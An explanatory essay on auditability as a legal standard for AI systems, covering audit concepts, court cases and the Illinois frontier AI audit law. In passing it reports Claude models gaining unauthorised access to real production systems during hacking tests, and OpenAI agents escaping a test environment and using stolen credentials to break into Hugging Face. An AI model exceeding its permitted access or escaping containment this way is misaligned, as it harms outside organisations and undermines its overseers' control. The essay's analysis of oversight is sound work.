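# Auditability as a legal standard for AI systems

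## What an audit is and why AI systems need examining

An AI system is auditable when qualified outsiders can examine it and the organisation behind it against stated criteria, and can gather enough evidence to support a finding. As a legal standard, auditability requires that organisation to keep its system and records in a condition that allows this. The idea is much older than AI. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and audits of workplace, food and aviation safety came later.

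The word "audit" has a looser meaning in AI than in accountancy. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) found that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. This does little harm in ordinary talk, but in a statute it may leave a company free to choose whichever of these activities is cheapest.

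### The parts of an audit

Accountants have defined the parts of an audit in the most detail. The usual list comes from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts. The list has five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to score each new applicant's likelihood of repayment, and refuses anyone who scores below a cut-off. If an outside firm audits the model, the firm is the auditor and the lender is the auditee, the party responsible for what is being audited. The third party consists of those who rely on the finding, here the applicants, the banking regulator and perhaps investors who buy the loans. Under the IAASB framework, the auditee may also rely on the report but cannot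 be the only one who does. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that the auditee, those who rely on the report or both may hire the auditor, who must demonstrate independence in every case.

The IAASB rules out vague expectations as criteria, so an auditor could not use "the model must be fair." With a suitable criterion, different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, and people who rely on the report can find out what the criterion was. For instance, a law might require that the loan approval rate for women be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. A lender that approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women would fail, because the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The same lender might pass if the law compared only men and women with the same income and repayment history, so the choice of criterion can decide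 the outcome.

Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the IAASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. It generally ranks evidence from outside the auditee above evidence from inside, what auditors observe themselves above what staff tell them, and records written at the time above later recollections, with exceptions. An auditor of the lender would therefore generally get better evidence by rerunning the model on a sample from the decision log than by accepting a summary from the lender's data team.

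Auditors can take measurements themselves or check the auditee's. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches, drawing on the authors' experience of auditing hiring software. Direct testing by the auditor guards better against rubber-stamping. Checking the auditee's tests costs less on a large job, and auditors don't have to judge the rigour of their own work. Either way, the audit has to end in a determination that readers can act on, such as a pass or a fail, and the report should convey how confident the auditor is in it.

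These parts are harder to pin down for a general-purpose model. Suppose a large frontier developer sells access to a model that writes text, programs and carries out tasks on a computer. The Illinois Act of 2026 defines such a developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before. An auditor has no single decision to count. The criteria might come from a statute or from the developer's own published policy, such as a promise not to release a model until its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. The subject could include the model, the filters around it, the security of the servers that hold it and the meetings at which staff decided to release it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues favour this wide view in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of drawing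 a conclusion about the whole organisation from a test of one component.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, certification and inspection

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Developers mostly use the word for behaviour tests, which give a model chosen inputs or tasks and score its responses. For example, a general-purpose model might answer 62 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. This measurement becomes audit evidence once somebody asks whether the score breaches a criterion, whether the developer tested the version it sells, and whether the developer left out any runs with worse results. Checking a specific claim of this sort is called verification. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose combine verification with evaluation and use non-public information.

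In red-teaming, people attack a system to draw out harmful outputs or expose weaknesses. Bogen points out that it serves two different aims. A team looking for unforeseen harms needs a wide range of testers who are free to test as they choose, while a team checking a particular safeguard may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Red-teaming does not have to produce a finding about compliance in either case. A red team that gets past a safeguard shows that it can fail, but an unsuccessful attempt shows less, because another team might have succeeded.

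A test carried out by outsiders is not necessarily an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments that supplement a developer's own staff during busy periods or in specialised fields, and says that these are less about judging the developer's claims. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on such terms, classes work by an external body as "first-party" if the body acts for an organisation and under its control. By this definition, a lender that pays consultants to test its model under its own direction is examining itself. The US Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 11-7 required banks to have their models evaluated, and Lam and colleagues likewise class these evaluations as internal audits.

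In certification, an independent body states that something meets specified requirements. Certification can follow an audit, but the auditor can also refuse to make such a statement. According to ISO/IEC, the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. They use "accreditation" only for a statement about the competence and impartiality of the assessing body.

The term "audit" is least settled when applied to inspections by a regulator. Lam and colleagues count the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections of food and drugs as external audits. ISO/IEC class regulators that protect consumers as "second parties", because these regulators represent users' interests, and define inspection as a technique that other bodies can use too. In practice, inspectors and private auditors differ in their legal powers. Inspectors are officials who can typically demand documents under a statute and start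 enforcement themselves. A private auditor depends on a contract, or on a law that obliges the auditee to cooperate, and reports to others who decide what to do.

### Why a learned model resists reading

A lawyer can read a contract and work out what happens if a borrower misses a payment. A programmer can do the same with a short program. If a lender's software had only one rule, "refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year", an auditor could read it and know the result for every applicant, including future ones.

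Developers do not write rules such as "refuse applicants with missed payments" into a learned model. They start with a network of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. The network turns an input into a list of numbers. Each layer of units multiplies those numbers by its weights, combines the results and passes them on, until the last layer produces a score or the next piece of text. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the desired one over a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of weights, billions of them in a general-purpose model, and no single weight represents a rule. An auditor who has the whole file can compute what the model does with any one input, but it is much harder to determine from the weights what it will do with all possible inputs.

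Some lenders use credit scorecards that fit on a page, which an auditor can read in full. But a credit model trained on many variables can pick up patterns the lender did not intend. For example, it may use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity even after the lender has deleted ethnicity from the data.

A general-purpose model may also refuse a request in one phrasing and comply with it in another, or change its answer because of something earlier in the conversation. What it can do also depends on the systems people connect it to. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during tests of its hacking ability. Each test was a fictional exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's prompt described the setting as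 a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. On a sealed network, the same behaviour would not have reached any real organisation's systems. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in the released versions, so the company was not testing exactly the system its customers use. Anthropic said that omitting these safeguards was standard for such tests.

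AI systems also change constantly, whereas a contract stays as signed until the parties amend it. Developers adjust models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them, so Brundage and colleagues expect some findings to become misleading within days or weeks. Accountants limit their conclusions about a process to the period they examined, and give no opinion on whether it will keep working. On that principle, a lender that retrains its model every quarter would learn only a limited amount about its summer model from an audit of the spring one.

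### Why the law might call in outsiders

An applicant who is refused a loan sees only that decision. Without the lender's approval rates for men and women, the applicant cannot tell whether the refusal was sound or discriminatory. A business that buys access to a general-purpose model can at least run its own tests, but it cannot see the developer's training records or unfavourable test results. Brundage and colleagues write that people outside the developers experience the benefits and risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

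Their other main argument is that developers have a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Even when everyone is honest, close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and a careful search can miss problems.

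The Claude incidents are an example. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's first automated search, over 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth incident, and that the company then widened the search to 481 million. As part of this work, Claude itself reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic concluded that there were no other cases "of similar or worse severity". The company deserves credit for looking again and publishing what it found. But readers have to take its word for how well the search worked and what counted as similar severity. An auditor could have given an independent view on both.

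There is some evidence that outsiders can find safety problems in AI systems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran before release. The tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. This evidence supports outside testing more directly than it supports full audits.

There are also serious doubts about AI audits. In CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy accept that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but they say it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and they see little agreement on which risks matter most. An audit based on weak tests could give people confidence but little knowledge. Lam and colleagues, drawing on the auditing scholar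 Michael Power, add that people who distrusted the company must now trust the auditor, who also needs checking. They propose publishing the criteria and at least part of the results, which makes the auditor's work easier to judge but does not remove the need for trust. Much of the case for AI audits also comes from people who do this kind of work. Lam and several colleagues work for BABL AI, a firm that performs audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work for the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research. The argument from conflict of interest seems sound whoever makes it, but their estimates of what audits can achieve deserve more caution.

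### What a statute has to settle

Lam and colleagues found that most proposed rules on AI audits gave little guidance on how to carry one out. Where legislators had gone into detail, it was mainly on independence. Under a law of that kind two auditors could examine the same lender, do quite different work and both comply. Anyone who drafts a duty to undergo audits therefore has to settle at least the following:

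- What does the auditor examine? It could be the lender's model alone, or also the staff who set the cut-off and override the scores.
- How does the auditor examine it, with which tests and records, and against which criteria?
- What access does the auditor get? Sending queries to a general-purpose model is one thing, and inspecting its weights, its training records and the minutes of release decisions is another.
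- Who may do the work, with what skills, and how free must they be from the company that they examine?
- How sure must the auditor be before reporting a finding?
- What does the finding change? An adverse report might block a release, lead to a penalty, or go into a file that nobody outside the company reads.

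## How auditability differs from transparency and explanation

A legislature that wants outsiders to examine AI systems could require companies to publish information about their systems (transparency), explain decisions to the people they affect (explainability), or keep systems and records in a state that an auditor can check (auditability). Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that people often conflate the three. The difference matters in law because a company can fully meet one of these duties and still fail another.

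### Definitions of auditability

The term "auditability" is older than its use for AI. The IT Law Wiki, an online reference, collects definitions from several fields. A US handbook on internet banking defines it as the degree to which people can trace and audit transactions through a system. Guidelines for cloud services define it as the ability to support a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging it against criteria. The cloud guidelines also include a practical test that logs should make it possible to answer "who?", "what?" and "when?"

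The EU's High-Level Expert Group gave an early and influential definition of auditability for AI in its 2019 ethics guidelines. As the IT Law Wiki reproduces it, an AI system is auditable if someone can assess its algorithms, data and design process. The group added that information about business models and intellectual property need not always be openly available, so a system can be auditable without everything about it being public. The definition does not specify who should assess the system or against what criteria.

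*Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (Li and Goel, 2024), a systematic review of academic and regulatory work, includes outsiders in its account of auditability. As quoted by Verma and colleagues, Li and Goel write that auditability enables "interested third parties to probe, understand, and review the algorithm's behavior" through the disclosure of information. It is unclear whether a model shown only to one appointed auditor would satisfy this. Li and Goel also list properties that enhance auditability, including traceability, reproducibility, transparency and explainability. On that view, transparency helps an audit but is distinct from auditability.

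Verma and colleagues themselves define an AI system as auditable if independent assessors can check, at every stage of its life, whether it meets ethical, legal and technical standards. Their definition applies "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", and it also covers the processes used to develop, test and maintain the system. This is the most useful of the three definitions for a statute because it requires both an independent assessor and a standard, but it is also very broad. An "ethical standard" could mean almost anything until somebody writes it down, and the IAASB would not accept an unwritten one as a criterion.

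*AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for continuous auditing, defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts, such as logs and documents, "for answering concrete audit questions". A system may therefore be auditable for one question and not for another. A lender might be able to prove its approval rates for last year but not which version of its model refused a particular applicant. So a legal duty to be "auditable" is vague unless it specifies which questions an audit must be able to answer.

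### Transparency, explainability, traceability and accountability

Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A lender that publishes a description of its credit model is more transparent than one that does not, even if the description is false.

Explainability concerns whether people can understand the reasons for a decision. A lender can explain a refusal if it can tell the applicant, in terms she can follow, that two missed payments brought her score below the cut-off. An auditor can often do without such explanations. To find out whether a lender approves women at 80 per cent of the rate for men, an auditor needs only reliable records of who applied and who got a loan. An explanation can also be clear but false, so somebody with access to the records has to check it.

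Traceability is narrower than transparency or explanation. A decision is traceable if someone can follow it back to the data, model version and people that produced it. Most audits of past decisions depend on traceability, but traceability alone does not give an auditor a standard for judging the decision or a right of access.

Auditability is a weaker condition than accountability. The legal scholar Novelli and co-authors define accountability as a relation of answerability, which requires a recognised authority, the possibility of interrogation and a limit on power. A lender could keep perfect records and still not be accountable, if no one ever asks to see them or no one has the power to act on an adverse finding. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), whose subtitle suggests a concern that audits may not lead to accountability, counts an independent assessment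 as an audit only if its objective, implicit or explicit, is accountability.

### Why the organisation has to be auditable too

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2024), a review of the field, distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of systems, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. A recent study of one technical property, robustness, shows why an auditor usually needs some of both, even though definitions that refer to an "AI system" can suggest that the software is enough.

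A system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Suppose a company claims that its image classifier stays at least 90 per cent accurate when the images carry a stated amount of visual noise. An auditor with a copy of the classifier can add the noise and measure the accuracy. But the auditor cannot tell from this measurement whether the company sells the version tested, whether staff chose 90 per cent after seeing the results, or who would decide to withdraw the product if accuracy fell next year. Those answers have to come from the company's records and staff.

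*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 requirements that any framework for such audits should meet, drawn from 74 publications selected from 2,890. Several concern the organisation directly. One calls for protocols that define who is responsible, when staff must escalate a problem and how they fix it. Another calls for a policy on access to datasets, source code, deployment details, logs and the company's internal evaluation results. Other requirements cover the auditor's conduct and independence.

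The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each of the 43 requirements. About 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and 41 requirements met the researchers' threshold for strong support, which was agreement from at least three-quarters of respondents and a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. The practitioners' comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains. For example, a hospital may keep excellent records and still depend on a cloud service that another company updates without notice.

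This is decent evidence of what people in the field think an audit needs, though weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied, and they may well have been those who already cared about the subject. It is also easy to agree that an audit should have clear responsibilities. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real robustness audits.

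The organisational half may be harder to secure. Verma and colleagues report, from earlier research, that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary, partly because they work on several projects at once. An auditor cannot later recreate records that nobody kept, so a duty of auditability has to start long before the audit, with what the company records and how long it keeps those records.

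### Three cases that separate the terms

Suppose a developer publishes a model's full weights, and a lender downloads them to assess applications. The lender adjusts the model several times and keeps no record of the versions, the instructions it gave the model or the answers it received. An auditor could support a finding about the published weights, because anyone can inspect them and run behaviour tests on them. The auditor could not support a finding about the lender's past decisions, because no one can establish what its system did to applicants. Even the published model may be less open than it looks, since *AI auditing* includes supposedly "open source" models among the products whose makers do not disclose their training data.

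Another lender publishes nothing about its credit model but lets an independent auditor examine it in a secure room. She can rerun the model on a sample of past applications and compare the results with the decision log, but she may not take copies. Cryptographic proofs can sometimes replace this kind of access. The auditor can determine whether the lender applied the model consistently and met the legal ratio of approval rates, while the public learns almost nothing about how the model works. The system is therefore auditable without being transparent, and a refused applicant still has no explanation.

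**A published formula with unrecorded inputs.** A housing office ranks applicants by a formula that it prints on its website:

score = 10 × (number of children) + 5 × (years on the waiting list)

Applicants need 40 points for a flat. A woman with two children who has waited four years gets 20 points for her children and 20 for her wait, so she should receive one. If a clerk enters three years by mistake, she gets 35 points and is refused. The office kept only the list of successful applicants, so an auditor cannot tell whether the formula or a clerk's error led to the refusal. The method is open and easy to explain, but the office must also record the inputs to make its individual decisions auditable.

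### The argument against requiring full disclosure

The case of the secure room suggests that a law could demand auditability and leave most secrets in place. Set out in full, the argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The purpose of scrutinising an AI system is to show whether people are justified in relying on it.
2. A competent examiner with enough access can show this.
3. Disclosure to everyone is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing it.
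4. Disclosure to everyone has costs, because it can destroy trade secrets, help attackers and teach people to game the system.

The conclusion is that the law should require auditability instead of full disclosure. Each premise has some merit but faces a real objection.

The premise about purpose fits investors and regulators well, but not an applicant whom a lender refuses. An investor who buys the lender's loans relies on the model that picked them, and he can learn from an audit whether that reliance is justified. The applicant does not rely on the model, because the lender is the one using it to judge her. If an audit finds that the model treats 98 per cent of applicants correctly, she still cannot tell whether she is among the other 2 per cent, or what she would have to say to get the decision changed. People harmed by a decision need reasons they can contest, and a general finding about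 the system does not provide them.

This objection defeats the premise as it stands, but it does not show that the law should require full disclosure. A file of model weights would be no more useful to the applicant than the audit report. She needs an explanation of her own case and someone to whom she can appeal. Adding a separate duty to give reasons would repair the argument, but it would then support two duties rather than auditability alone.

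The premise about the examiner holds only if the audit is good, and secrecy can hide a poor one. If an auditor tests last year's version, or accepts the lender's own summary of its data, the public sees the same "pass" as it would after months of careful work. Verma and colleagues quote Michael Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable", which suggests that companies may also learn to produce whatever records satisfy auditors, and that auditors may come to look only at those records.

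Lam and colleagues propose publishing the criteria and some of the results, which would partly address the problem. The law could also require publication of the method and any gaps in the auditor's access. Illinois moves partly in this direction by allowing publication with redactions. A regulator could also repeat a sample of audits in full. Either measure would make careless work riskier for the auditor, though readers still could not check the evidence themselves.

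The open-weight model and the housing formula support the claim that disclosure is not sufficient, and the secure room supports the claim that it is not necessary. The best objection is a practical one, that outsiders sometimes look where an appointed auditor would not. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which reported systemic racial bias in COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to predict reoffending. Closed systems also skew what outside researchers can study. According to *AI auditing*, many data audits examine open-source datasets and try to generalise to the wider industry, because most companies do not disclose their training data.

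These are good reasons to publish some things, such as test results and statistics on decisions, but weaker reasons to replace audits with publication. Nobody has a duty to read what a company publishes, and the systems that affect the fewest or poorest people may attract no volunteers to examine them.

Security is the most straightforward risk of disclosure, because an attacker who holds a model's weights can search in private for inputs that get past its safeguards. The risk of gaming depends on the input. Some applicants will lie about how long they have lived at one address if they learn that a lender rewards long residence. But when a lender penalises missed payments, the easiest way for applicants to use that knowledge is to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. The harm to trade secrets is the hardest to judge from outside, because the company claiming the secret benefits from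 withholding it. A fair approach would make the company prove the harm of disclosing each item it wants to withhold. Judges have dealt with such claims in three well-documented cases.

### The Houston teachers

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a school district that used a secret algorithm to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS scored teachers by comparing their students' growth in test scores with the statewide average. It then divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index. Teachers with an index below −2 were placed in the lowest of five bands. For example, a score of −3.0 with a standard error of 1.5 gives an index of exactly −2.0, which is just outside the lowest band, while the same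 score with a standard error of 1.4 gives about −2.1, which is inside it.

The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by scores from SAS's algorithms. SAS would not show the algorithms to the teachers or even to the district, which admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having far greater access to the code than any teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's score after finding a mistake, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change everyone else's results.

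The teachers relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory samples had been destroyed. The court agreed that the same principle applied and that due process required the teachers to have an opportunity to test the accuracy of the scores on their own behalf. It did not order SAS to reveal anything. The court wrote that if a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

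Summaries of the decision tend to leave out its limits. The court allowed the teachers' claim about fair procedure to proceed, but did not decide it in their favor. It threw out their claim that the scores were irrational, reasoning that the constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The court also used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had run its own method correctly on the right data, not that the method measured good teaching.

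A proper audit would certainly have helped in this case, but one that the district commissioned might not have been enough, because the right to test the scores belonged to the teachers. An expert working for a dismissed teacher under a duty of confidence might have satisfied the court without exposing SAS's secrets to its competitors, though the court did not have to decide that.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

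In Britain, the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) concerned a public body that had not checked its software at all. South Wales Police used cameras that compared passing faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued that the police had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased. He did not allege that it was, and there was no evidence of bias in this particular product. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This is a continuing duty about process, and an authority cannot delegate it.

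The police offered a review of 290 alerts by an officer who concluded that he had seen no bias. In the review, 124 of the 188 alerts for men and 84 of the 102 for women were false. The court replied that he had the wrong statistics, because he did not know how many men and women had walked past without setting off an alert. Those numbers affect which group had the higher rate of false alerts. In a hypothetical case where the cameras scanned 50,000 men and 50,000 women, false alerts would have affected 0.25 per cent of the men and 0.17 per cent of the women. If they had scanned 80,000 men and 20,000 women, the figures would have been 0.16 and 0.42 per cent.

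Nobody could supply the real totals, because the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who did not match. The deletion was a sensible privacy safeguard, but it made one kind of audit impossible. The police might have tested the software separately on faces of known sex and ethnicity. The court accepted that the information was unobtainable and held that the software might still have a bias "which needs to be tested". An officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but this did not help the police's case, since people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

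The manufacturer regarded the exact make-up of its training data as commercially sensitive. Its witness instead gave assurances that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. An expert for Bridges replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges declined to choose between the two witnesses and relied instead on the fact that the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification". The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not discharge the duty of the police.

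Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a legal duty of auditability. The words "independent verification" suggest that a confidential examination could have been acceptable, without showing the public the training data. In practice, a police force would have to negotiate access before it buys the software. However, the duty binds only public authorities, so a private lender could not be sued under it for failing to test its credit model. The remedy was also limited to a declaration that the police had not complied.

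### A refused phone contract in Austria

In the EU case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little. The information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what she would need: her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor and, so that she could check it all, a list of other scores from the six months before and after.

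The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

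This ruling is the clearest judicial support for treating explanation as a separate duty. Full disclosure of the algorithm would not have given CK an adequate explanation, and neither would a favourable audit report that she could not use to challenge the refusal.

The court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Because this weighing must be done case by case, EU law rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company can no longer refuse access just by claiming secrecy, but it does not have to make its methods public.

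It is less clear how this will work in practice. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and an added burden on the authorities. The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority or court could check for itself that the company's information was accurate, but the Court of Justice's answer concerns how much the person may see. It does not expressly require anyone to rerun the model to find out whether the company applied the procedure it describes. An official could therefore read the formula and balance the interests carefully without discovering that the score was produced in a different way.

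## What the law asks auditors to examine

A statute that requires only an examination leaves a wide choice of what to examine. An official who reads a credit company's formula and an auditor who reruns its model could both report that they had examined the system. An auditor can examine four main things: the system's documents and design, the organisation's internal controls, the system's behaviour, and its effects in use.

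### Four objects of an audit

The documents include design specifications, descriptions of the training data, test plans and published policies. A lender's specification might show that its model takes postcode as an input, which would alert an auditor that postcode may be standing in for ethnicity. But a document describes the system as its writer understood it. Someone who read only the prompt for the Claude tests, for example, would probably have concluded that the models had no internet access.

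Internal controls are the procedures an organisation uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. An auditor typically asks who had to approve a step, then looks for proof that this person did so. In the Claude case, an auditor might have asked who was responsible for confirming with the outside firm that the network was sealed. A similar question arises about OpenAI, whose agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). An organisation with good controls can still produce a bad system. A lender's staff may hold every meeting and sign every form, yet approve a model that accepts women at 75 per cent of the rate for men, because no procedure required them to compare the two rates.

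An auditor who examines behaviour would find that ratio by running the model on a sample of applications, but this test would not show what people do with the scores. Suppose the model accepts 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.83, above a legal minimum of 0.80. If loan officers then refuse 50 of the women it accepted but none of the men, the ratio of final approvals is 450 to 600, or 0.75. With a general-purpose model, a behaviour test can show that a reworded request gets past a safeguard, but not that managers saw this result and released the model anyway.

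The effects in use are what happens to people afterwards. A year of repayment records might show that women repay more often than men with the same score, which would suggest that the cut-off is too strict for women. But nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid, so the records are least informative about people harmed by a wrong refusal. For a frontier developer, reports of misuse could reveal that criminals are using its model for fraud, but they give no warning of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. A law about rare and extreme risks therefore has to rely mostly on documents, controls and behaviour.

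### The Illinois audit subsection

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is such a law and the first in the United States to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. It addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

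From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages these risks. The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. An auditor who starts work in January 2028 will therefore find almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rule, although California has required a similar framework since January 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before January 2028.

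The scope of the audit is compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 of the Act. Besides the framework, Section 10 requires:

- a review of the framework at least once a year;
- a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- regular summaries, sent to the state's emergency management agency, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models;
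- no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

Read literally, the Act does not require the auditor to check compliance with the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (Section 15) or with the protections for whistleblowers (Section 20). An auditor can still examine some of this, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but need not check whether a report reached the state on time. Summaries by law firms, including Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describe a broader audit that covers compliance with the whole Act.

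The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm can therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit.

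Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large fees from the developer for other work could also be its auditor.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security measures to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to review material on its premises and demand confidentiality. These precautions are reasonable when a company's files could help an attacker, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may find it hard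 to show later what evidence supported a finding.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff real power;
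- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer then has 30 days to put a redacted copy and a short summary of the findings on its website, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The developer keeps the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

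The Act is less clear about whether state officials can see the full report. The audit subsection gives them access on request, but "with redactions", and gives them no right to an unredacted copy. However, another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials would sometimes have them.

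The agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for these duties if, among other things, it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Latham & Watkins mention a June 2026 presidential order that set up a review process for new frontier models, but that process is voluntary.

### Why the Illinois audit tests behaviour only indirectly

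Commentators disagree about how deep the Illinois audit goes. The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to include checking that measures to reduce risk work. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a narrower audit, in which the auditor checks that a developer followed its own published framework but does not evaluate the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

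The law's text supports a modest reading of the auditor's job, which is mainly to check whether the developer followed its own framework. Section 10 requires the developer to write a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and the security of unreleased weights, but the section sets no thresholds itself.

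How much this reveals depends on how specific the developer's commitments are. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that scores above 60 per cent on a named virology test until two outside red teams have tried and failed to get past its biological safeguards. An auditor can look up the score, the dates and the teams' reports. If another developer writes that it takes biological risk seriously and may consult experts, it can comply by doing almost nothing. The NYU Stern Center finds similar wording in existing frameworks, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

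The penalties may make the problem worse by encouraging developers to promise less. If a developer breaks its own framework, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers must also publish their frameworks, which encourages them to promise more because customers and journalists can compare their promises. It is hard to say which pressure will be stronger.

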